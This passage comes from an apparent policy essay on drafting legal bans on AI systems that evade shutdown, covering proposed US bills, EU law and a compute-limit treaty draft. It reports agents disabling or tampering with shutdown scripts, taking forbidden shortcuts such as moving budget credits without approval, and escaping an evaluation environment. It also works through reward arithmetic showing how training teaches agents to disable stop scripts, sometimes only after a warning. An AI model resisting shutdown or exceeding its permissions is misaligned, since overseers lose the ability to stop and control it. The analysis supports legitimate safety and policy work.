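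The organisers based the principle on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society text from 2018 that requires an institution to terminate an AI system it has set up once human control is no longer possible. The 2025 version applies the duty earlier, during development, so that nobody builds a system that an order to terminate would come too late to stop.

Both the principle and the effect clause ignore the developer's aim, but they would catch different systems. An agent might try to disable its shutdown script and fail because it runs in a locked facility with a physical switch it cannot touch. People can still terminate that agent, so it satisfies the principle, but it may breach the effect clause. A perfectly obedient model whose weights are on ten thousand private computers would violate the principle without evading shutdown, because no authority could terminate every copy at once.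 The principle fits the concern that people may lose the ability to stop a system, but the effect clause is better suited to catching a tendency to evade shutdown while people can still stop the system.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed text of this kind is the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Both versions were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 to pursue it. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines without reference to what the developer wanted. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence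 ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system qualifies if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Casar also named the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This ban reaches well beyond the specimen clause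 because it covers possession, and so applies to someone who merely downloads a finished model.

The sponsors have described the bill's treatment of shutdown in two ways. On 3 September, before they introduced the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. The 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, does not mention shutdown when it describes the ban. It mentions the ability only as one whose removal a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise.

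If the ban covers subverting shutdown, a model that can do it is illegal as soon as it exists. If subverting shutdown falls only within the department's work, the developer has a fault to fix under supervision. It is unclear from the sponsors' releases whether subverting shutdown is itself a precursor trait. An agent that edits its own shutdown script might fall under the ban anyway, because it has arguably modified its own functions or got around a restriction, but an agent that merely stalls has done neither.

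The bill's penalties, which run to 20 years in prison, apply only to reckless or intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who released a model after tests had revealed evasion would therefore risk prison. An engineer who did not know of the evasion would not, although the model would still be unlawful because the ban depends on what the system displays.

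Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, citing the sponsors' own September press release. The release warned that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both abilities, and either is enough for a model to be banned. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way.

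The sponsors had largely accepted this consequence two months earlier. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Sanders replied to the charge of alarmism in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, saying that it was better to be called an alarmist than to be "asleep at the wheel". Roll Call reported that Casar also told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers only systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. But it does not answer Reason's objection, because the precursor ban, as Reason describes it, applies to any system with a listed trait.

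The two sides agree on much of what the bill would do but disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Some people who want regulation side with the critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a ban that was permanent and bound only the United States.

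Reason's criticism applies only partly to an effect clause on shutdown. Companies buy models because they speed up research, so banning that ability would remove something valuable, but few customers want an agent that refuses to stop. However, some current models evade shutdown in tests, and a loosely worded effect clause could also make them illegal immediately.

### Banning the precursor instead of the catastrophe

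Reason complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The lawyer Katalina Hernández argues that a serious ban has to do this. Her *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If only the final outcome identifies what is banned, a court cannot apply the rule until humanity is extinct and no courts remain.

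The law should therefore prohibit the abilities and conditions that make the catastrophe possible. Hernández gives autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as examples, and wants strict liability for them. The European Union's AI Act relies mostly on fines and does not stop a company from building a prohibited system internally. She expects firms to treat it as multinationals treat tax law, staying just inside the letter of the rule while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of it. She warns that if lawyers do not supply precise definitions, policymakers will settle for whatever is easiest to measure, probably computing power, and companies will find ways around it.

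Her legal comparisons support the argument unevenly. European product liability law makes manufacturers pay for defective products however careful they were, but only after somebody has suffered damage. European data protection law applies earlier, since a company can break it through poor security before any data leaks, but it is not fully strict. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. American export control comes closest to what she wants. An exporter can owe a civil penalty for shipping without a licence whatever it intended, even if nobody has misused the goods, although the criminal offence requires wilfulness.

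Hernández credits nuclear treaties with clear thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The plutonium and uranium figures are amounts the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from an export arrangement that is not a treaty. States did find it useful to agree on numbers, but they used them mostly to decide what to watch and less often to decide what was illegal.

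Most of her objection to outcome definitions does not apply to a ban on models that evade shutdown, even though this ban also defines what it forbids by a result. Unlike extinction, that result comes early enough for someone to act on it. An agent that disables a stop script in a sealed test environment has hurt nobody, and its developer can switch off the whole machine and retrain it. In her terms, shutdown evasion is a precursor, much like replication or deception.

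The clause has to count failed attempts and evasions in tests as breaches. If "evade" meant only a lasting escape from human control, the clause would have the same fault as the extinction definitions, because the authorities could prove a breach only after they had lost the power to respond. The clause should also count stalling and false reports of having stopped, which a ban written with dramatic escapes in mind could easily miss.

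### Three meanings of "exhibit"

The word "exhibits" in the early summary of the American bill by Sanders and Casar could mean that a system is able to evade shutdown, that it tends to, or that it did so once. The specimen clause has the same ambiguity in "systems that evade shutdown", although ordinary usage suggests a tendency or a past act rather than an ability. "A dog that bites" usually means one with a habit of biting, and sometimes one that has bitten somebody once, but not one that is merely able to bite.

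If ability is enough, the clause becomes:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent the production of AI systems able to evade shutdown.

A ban on models that are able to evade shutdown would cover an agent that maintains servers, even if it has always obeyed orders to stop, because an agent that can edit start-up scripts can edit its own. It would cover most competent coding agents for the same reason. Still, a thief or a careless customer may need only a new instruction or a little fine-tuning to make such a model evade shutdown, and the summary's words "can easily be modified to exhibit" address that risk. Inspectors can also test for the ability by telling the model to evade shutdown and watching whether it succeeds. But the developer could comply only by making the agent worse at its job or by running it where it could not use its skills to prevent shutdown. In the latter case, whether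 the model was lawful would depend on where it ran.

If the parties mean a tendency, they need to say when it counts:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent the production of AI systems that tend to evade shutdown under the conditions listed in the Annex.

This wording permits the obedient server agent but bans the coding agent that edits its script to finish more tasks. It fits the argument for the effect clause best, since operators worry about what an agent is likely to do when ordered to stop. It is also the hardest to write, because the annex has to specify the tasks, the form of the stop order, the agent's tools and the failure rate that the parties will tolerate. A developer could train its agent to stop only under those conditions, which is the kind of avoidance that Hernández fears. The annex would therefore need some conditions that developers do not see in advance.

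The remaining possibility is that one occurrence is enough:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent the production of AI systems that have evaded shutdown.

A single reliable log would prove the breach, and nobody would have to agree on a tolerable rate. But whether a developer is in breach would depend heavily on how often people use the system. If a well-behaved agent evades one stop order in 100,000 and its customers send it a million a week, it will evade about ten of them weekly, and its developer will almost certainly be in breach. A bad agent that evades one order in ten but has received only five has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of having obeyed them all, so it is more likely than not to be lawful.

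Under this wording, a government could license a model in March, and its production could become unlawful in June because the model evaded shutdown. Developers who ran more tests would also find more breaches. Excluding evasions in tests would avoid this, but the clause would then apply only after an agent had evaded a real operator. An evasion in ordinary use is better treated as a reason to investigate. Investigators could run the model many times under similar conditions to find out whether it evades shutdown regularly or did so by accident.

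## Wordings that combine the two or avoid the choice

The purpose clause misses evasion that nobody wanted, and the effect clause misses a developer who tries to build an evading agent and fails. Drafters could cover both by joining the clauses:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent training that has the purpose or the effect of making an AI system evade shutdown.

This wording keeps the main advantage of each clause, since an inspector could act on either a plan to reward evasion or a model that evades shutdown. European law has used similar phrases for decades, so courts and regulators have had to work out what each half means.

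### Object, objective and effect in European law

The EU's competition rules ban agreements between companies that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". In 1966 the Court of Justice applied the phrase to Grundig, a German maker of radios and televisions, which had promised its French distributor that it would keep other dealers' Grundig products out of France. The court held that once an agreement has such an object, nobody needs to examine its effects. If two cement makers agree on a price, for example, the authorities can fine them without showing that any builder paid more. If an agreement has no such object, the authorities must show its effect on competition, which usually takes a lot of economic evidence.

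The court determines an agreement's "object" mainly from its terms and economic setting. In a 2014 judgment on French bank cards, it repeated that the companies' intentions may be relevant but are not necessary. An inspector applying this test to AI would examine the reward rule and the practice tasks. If an agent can earn its reward only by disabling a stop script, the object of its training is evasion, whatever the managers intended. The inspector could show that from the training files without interviewing anyone.

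The shortcut is fair in competition law because regulators have seen many cartels and know that price-fixing nearly always hurts customers. The 2014 judgment therefore limited it to agreements that are harmful enough by nature. Nobody has comparable experience with AI training. Competition law also lets companies defend an agreement by proving that it brings benefits which consumers share, but the joined clause has no such defence, even for a laboratory that trains a model organism.

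Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for AI systems. It bans the sale or use of systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, confirm that intent is not required. They apply the ban even to techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it, for instance because deception improved its performance on its intended task. The coding agent that edits its shutdown script to finish more tasks learned to do so in the same way.

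The guidelines then make an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, which does not count as a manipulative technique if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission treats a chatbot that makes up facts in much the same way, if the company has warned its users and built in safeguards. The exception would be hard to apply to the coding agent, because editing the script is how the agent gets its remaining tasks done, whereas a made-up fact usually does nothing for the chatbot's task.

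The AI Act therefore shows that legislators will accept "objective or effect" wording for AI, but only with several limits on the effect part. The harm must be significant, the company's precautions can matter, and the Commission wants a narrow reading because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The joined clause for shutdown has none of these limits. Its main weakness is that it contains the whole effect clause, so a government that rejected the effect clause for fear of punishing careful developers would reject the joined clause for the same reason.

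### The ban on nudification apps

A more recent European ban keeps purpose as one ground but replaces bare effect with a narrower test. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not market a system intended to make such images. Nor may it market a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way it is built, without significant technical modification, and it lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

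In the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, the European Union explains that companies may still develop image generation. Their safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely. An app that advertises undressing strangers is therefore illegal because of its purpose, while a general image generator is legal if its filters work.

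Adapted to shutdown, the wording might be:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent the release of any AI system made to evade shutdown, and of any other AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly evades shutdown and lacks adequate safeguards.

"Reproducibly" is a useful addition, because it spares a developer whose agent evaded a stop order once if investigators cannot make it happen again.

The word "safeguards" causes more trouble for agents than for image models. An image company can put a filter between the model and its customers. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a stop mechanism that it cannot interfere with, such as a separate program that ends its process. A developer could comply by installing one without reducing the agent's tendency to evade shutdown. If someone then stole the weights, the copy would still have that tendency but would lack the stop mechanism.

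Before the EU adopted its ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) raised a similar worry about copies. It warned that the ban might apply too broadly to open-source AI, and argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be held responsible for other people who break the safeguards. Under the final text, the corrections a company must make depend partly on how it distributes its system. This leniency makes sense when it takes a malicious user to defeat the filter, but an agent that evades shutdown may itself defeat the safeguard while doing an ordinary job for an honest customer.

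It is not yet settled how good a safeguard must be, even for images. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Foreseeability and the pathogen rules

A foreseeability clause applies a similar idea to training:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent training whose purpose or reasonably foreseeable result is an AI system that evades shutdown.

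Its supporters can say that it holds developers responsible only for what they could have avoided. It covers a company that suspects its agent will disable maintenance scripts and would rather not know, but not one that was honestly and reasonably surprised. An investigator also has less to prove than under the recklessness standard in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because the test is what a competent developer in the same position would have expected, regardless of what this developer knew.

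American rules on dangerous pathogens have used several versions of this test. Some virologists alter viruses to find out which mutations might make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, but an experiment with another purpose can also produce such a virus. A 2012 government policy combined effect, purpose and foreseeability by covering work with listed agents that produced certain dangerous effects, aimed to produce them, or could reasonably be anticipated to produce them.

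The White House science office's May 2024 policy relied chiefly on foreseeability. It covered research that was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways, as well as research that actually did so. Under the policy's definition of that phrase, experts in the field had to expect the outcome with more than trivial likelihood, but they did not need to be confident of it. Outcomes they thought technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

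On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers activities that "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, which is close to "purpose or effect". The order required agencies to suspend federal funding for such research until a new policy was ready, and gave the science office 120 days to produce one. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

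An experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded through an American grant to the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, shows how wording can affect whether and when a rule applies. Mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. In October 2021 the National Institutes of Health told Congress that this result was unexpected and that the researchers had not set out to produce it. On that account, a rule about aims would not have covered the experiment. A rule about results would have covered it only once the mice were ill. A rule about what experts anticipate could have applied beforehand, but virologists disagreed about what anyone should have anticipated.

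### What a developer could foresee

Evasion is easier to foresee now than it was a few years ago. Theorists had predicted since at least 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, but a developer could then reasonably have answered that no real model had done so. A company can no longer reasonably say this if its agent resembles those that sabotaged shutdown scripts in published experiments. This applies even if the company never read about the experiments, because the test is what a competent developer would know.

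The clause needs to specify what the developer must foresee. If it is enough to foresee that an agent will evade some stop order somewhere, the clause bans almost all training, since even a well-behaved agent will probably evade one after receiving enough of them. Requiring the developer to foresee the exact method and setting would leave almost nothing banned, since hardly anyone predicts, for example, that an agent will overwrite line 12 of a maintenance script.

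A workable clause lies between these readings and could follow the American definition of "reasonably anticipated". Suppose a company plans to reward finished tasks, uses stop scripts to interrupt some training runs, and does nothing to discourage tampering. If published tests of similar training found evasion in one in ten interrupted runs, experts would expect it here too, and the training would be unlawful. If the company adds a penalty for tampering, and published tests of that method found almost no evasion, the training would be lawful even if the finished agent unexpectedly evaded shutdown. The parties would still have to agree on a threshold rate of evasion, as they would under an effect clause.

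As a result, the law changes with the research literature. A newly published experiment could make a lawful training method unlawful within months. This is reasonable in principle, since doctors and engineers also have to keep up with research, but it gives companies a reason to withhold their own findings. A company that publishes an alarming result makes evasion foreseeable for its rivals and supplies evidence against itself. An international agency could reduce the problem by publishing a list of training methods known to produce evasion and requiring companies to submit their test results to the agency. Developers would then know the legal status of at least the listed methods.

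Hindsight is a further difficulty, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), about a quarter of people judging in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against floods, but more than half of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city negligent for not having paid. An inspector who has just watched an agent disable its off-switch also knows the outcome. Developers should therefore have to write down what they expect before a training run begins, and inspectors should judge that forecast on the evidence available at the time.

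### Evasion as a trigger for duties

The Wuhan grant also contained a rule that did not depend on anyone's forecast. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original, the researchers had to stop those experiments and send NIH the data. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such growth promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A treaty could treat shutdown evasion the same way, by attaching duties to it instead of making it illegal.

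A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), takes this approach. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it defines a "covered incident" to include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down". A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, from suspending some users' access to shutting the system down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

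None of this depends on what the developer wanted. The bill's wording on sabotage does not require that the AI system did the sabotaging, so it would arguably cover an employee who blocked the order. A company would break the law by failing to report an evasion or defying the order that followed, not merely because its agent evaded shutdown. Civil penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The company's culpability and good faith would affect only the size of the penalty.

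Supporters present the bill as good for business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, in a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

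The bill's main weakness is that evasion during testing does not count as a covered incident. An incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can find the faults. The exclusion sensibly protects companies that test honestly, but it also means that a laboratory could watch its agent disable a stop script in 50 of 100 tests and have no incident to report. At most, the results might justify milder precautions, because under the bill the department must consider measures triggered by evidence of a credible risk.

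Even the break-out that prompted the bill might have fallen outside it. The news agency Anadolu noted that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the episode would not necessarily have activated the emergency powers. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that an environment is no longer controlled once agents have escaped from it. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the escape was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer these systems to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a laboratory that kept its most dangerous agent for its own use could fall outside the rules.

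A treaty could attach the duties to test results as well:

> Each Party shall require developers to test AI systems for shutdown evasion, to report any evasion they find, and to repair or withdraw the system.

This wording removes much of the reason not to test, because developers breach it by failing to test, report or repair. It also allows for developers who may not know how to prevent evasion at the first attempt. Similarly, American car makers must tell the government about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it and then repair the cars free of charge, whether or not anyone was careless.

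This system has failed in the same industry. General Motors employees knew for years about an ignition switch that could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags, but the company did not recall the cars until 2014. It paid a civil penalty of $35 million for reporting late. That was the legal maximum at the time, but trivial for a company of its size. A duty to report works only if someone outside the company can find out what it knew, and if concealing a defect costs the company more than a recall.

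AI models also differ from cars in that they may be impossible to recall, because a company cannot get back model weights it has published. The duty to test therefore has to apply before release, and a developer should have to finish any repair before using the agent, even inside the company. With that addition, the duty comes close to an effect clause with a grace period. It still permits the training itself, so a laboratory may lawfully keep an agent that evades shutdown for as long as the repair takes, and someone could steal it in the meantime.

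### Limits on computing power and research

All these wordings require someone to examine either a developer's expectations or a model's conduct. A treaty could instead limit what goes into training:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent training runs that use more than 10^24 operations.

The number comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft is another version of the treaty text that contains the presumption about forbidden aims. It is meant to prevent the creation of systems that would make shutdown evasion catastrophic, and it never mentions evasion itself as an offence.

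Its limits depend on the number of calculations used in a run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or oversight |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

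Training in the monitored range may use only methods on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily train a large model in secret.

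Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing power as a substitute. They also considered the "specifically designed" wording of the blinding laser protocol but found it too weak, because it does not stop anyone from accidentally making the kind of system they want to prevent. A limit on the computing operations used in training applies whether a developer makes such a system deliberately or by accident. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can check compliance by finding the chips and monitoring their use.

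The limit also bans a great deal of harmless training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but a company could not train a new one of that size, even one that always stopped at the first request. The limit on further training could also hinder safety. A company that needed more than 10^23 operations to retrain a large existing agent to obey stop orders would have to ask for an exception.

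Limits on computing power also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10^24 operations would need about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, just enough to require a report. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips, among other areas. To check compliance, it suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work and live. It exempts research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* version is broader still and restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop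 or use.

These burdens may be justified if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. They are hard to justify as a remedy for shutdown evasion alone, partly because the limits would miss some of the clearest cases. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text (a word or part of one). Training an existing model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of examples of disabling off-switches would therefore use about 4 × 10^19 operations. That is less than 1/200 of the level at which the draft requires a report, although the training would breach even the purpose clause.

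The draft also leaves some questions of motive and behaviour open. Its research rules cover training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", which is a test of purpose, and improvements that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", which requires a forecast. In the monitored range, the technical body may pause a training run if it sees worrying behaviour. If an inspector saw an agent edit its stop script during such a run, they would have to decide whether one edit was enough to justify a pause, without a definition of evasion in the treaty.

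## Whether ordinary agentic training produces shutdown evasion

The purpose clause and the effect clause differ most over agents that evade shutdown even though nobody trained them to, so the choice between the clauses depends heavily on how often ordinary training produces such agents.

### A reward for finishing

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1 point for a finished task and nothing for an unfinished one. In one training run in five, a script shuts the agent down before it finishes. The agent can disable the script at the start of a run, but the scorer deducts 0.05 points for the time this takes. An agent that leaves the script alone averages 0.80 points per run, while one that disables it always finishes and scores 0.95. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to make the agent disable the script more often, although the reward rule contains nothing about shutdown.

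With these rewards, disabling the script raises the agent's average reward whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 5 per cent. If the agent receives a warning first, it can do better still by disabling the script only after the warning. It then loses reward for disabling the script in only one run in five, and its average reward is 0.99. This behaviour is also harder to notice, because the agent does nothing wrong until someone tries to stop it.

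The developer can reverse the result by changing the reward for an interrupted run. If a shut-down run counts as finished, an agent that leaves the script alone scores 1.00, which is more than both 0.95 and 0.99. Giving interrupted runs half the full reward is not enough, because that agent would then score only 0.90.

Giving interrupted runs full reward can also encourage the agent to cause shutdowns. If the tasks are so hard that the agent finishes only 60 per cent of them, it would get more reward by triggering its own shutdown immediately than by working. The developer could instead give an interrupted run a reward of 0.6, the average for such tasks. The agent would then gain nothing by causing a shutdown and lose 0.05 by preventing one.

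Removing interrupted runs from the training data, a seemingly simpler remedy, can make shutdown evasion worse. If a warning comes before every shutdown, this removes the runs in which the agent obeyed, and the only remaining runs with a warning are those in which it disabled the shutdown script.

An algorithm can strengthen only what an agent does in training, so an agent that never touches the script learns nothing from these rewards about disabling it. If training includes no shutdowns, disabling the script lowers the reward by 0.05 and gains nothing. An agent trained without shutdowns might still evade shutdown later if it had learned to get past whatever blocks its task, such as a locked file or a failed installation, and treated a stop script as another obstacle. Only experiments can show whether agents generalise like this.

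### What the theory assumes

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), written long before there were capable agents to test, Stephen Omohundro argued that rational agents with very different goals would share some subgoals, including self-preservation. As *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, self-preservation raises an agent's chance of achieving its goals later. The argument assumes an agent that already pursues goals rationally, so it cannot show that a particular kind of training produces one.

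Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of this argument mathematical. In their models, an agent moves between states, and shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that agents tend to avoid such states because entering one gives up every other option. Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk into a hall with four rooms and stay in whichever it likes. If the rewards for these five outcomes are assigned at random, shutdown is the best only one time in five.

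The theorem therefore depends on counting over many possible reward rules and on agents that follow the best policy for each. But developers do not choose reward rules at random, and no trained model behaves optimally.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to bring the argument closer to real training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward rule that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In a situation unlike any in training, swapping two rewards in a rule that favours shutdown then gives an equally likely rule that favours staying on. More alternatives to shutdown allow more such swaps, so the agent becomes unlikely to accept shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models apply what they learned in familiar cases to new ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.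 Thorstad does accept that current training may include too few shutdown requests for the right lesson to carry over.

In a different model, the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the agent is considering an action with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its operator and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits, and the operator allows the action only when it is good, the average is 6, so the agent does best by letting the operator decide.

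This result also holds only if the agent is trying to do what the operator wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the operator to judge well. If the operator judged no better than a coin toss, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to go ahead. A coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes does not obviously meet even the first condition.

In a related argument, Thorstad questions a condition of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about disobeying a request, much as a dog may prefer to eat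 something disgusting but drop it when told to. The theory therefore predicts opposite behavior for agents with different goals, and it does not establish which goals ordinary training produces.

### How often current models do it

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), the most detailed recent measurement, found rule-breaking shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. It gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. Every model ran three times on eight versions of each job. Two Gemini models from Google accounted for 57 of the 86 runs with shortcuts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

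That figure is not a rate of shutdown evasion, because only two of the seven jobs involve shutdown controls. In one, the agent has to save another model's training run from a cost-cutting system that is about to end it, so the agent is not protecting itself. The other job is closer to shutdown evasion, because the agent has to finish an analysis on a virtual machine that is due to close and can tamper with the controls to keep the machine open. This job was among the three that produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, but its count also includes forged submissions, and a later review found no real shortcut in three of its flagged runs.

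Agents' use of the shortcut depended most on whether they needed it. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number rose to 37. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it less often if it did not help with the job. This is what one would expect from the reward arithmetic, but the researchers tested already trained models and did not vary their training, so they could not show that rewarding task completion caused it.

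Misunderstanding explains these results less well. In 69 of the 83 runs where the review confirmed a shortcut, the agent had opened a document stating the relevant rules or limits before it acted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note, however, that opening a document does not prove the agent understood it. In one job, both GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 were 500 credits short of a budget target, and the rules required the finance department's approval to take credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later.

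Clearer rules still helped. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles instead of working around them cut this to 4 of 18.

Biyani and colleagues' stop orders are a more direct test of shutdown, and there too the results depended heavily on the task.

Developers' reports from everyday use suggest that serious misbehaviour of any kind is rare. In a 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that such misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions and was aimed at finishing the user's task. Its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. But most users never try to stop an agent during a task, so a low rate across all use does not rule out a much higher rate among interrupted runs.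 If one run in 10,000 included a stop order and the agent evaded half of those orders, the overall rate of evasion would be only 0.005 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same tasks. These flags cover much more than shutdown. OpenAI later added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

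### The Palisade tests and the dispute over instructions

The best-known experiments on shutdown evasion come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

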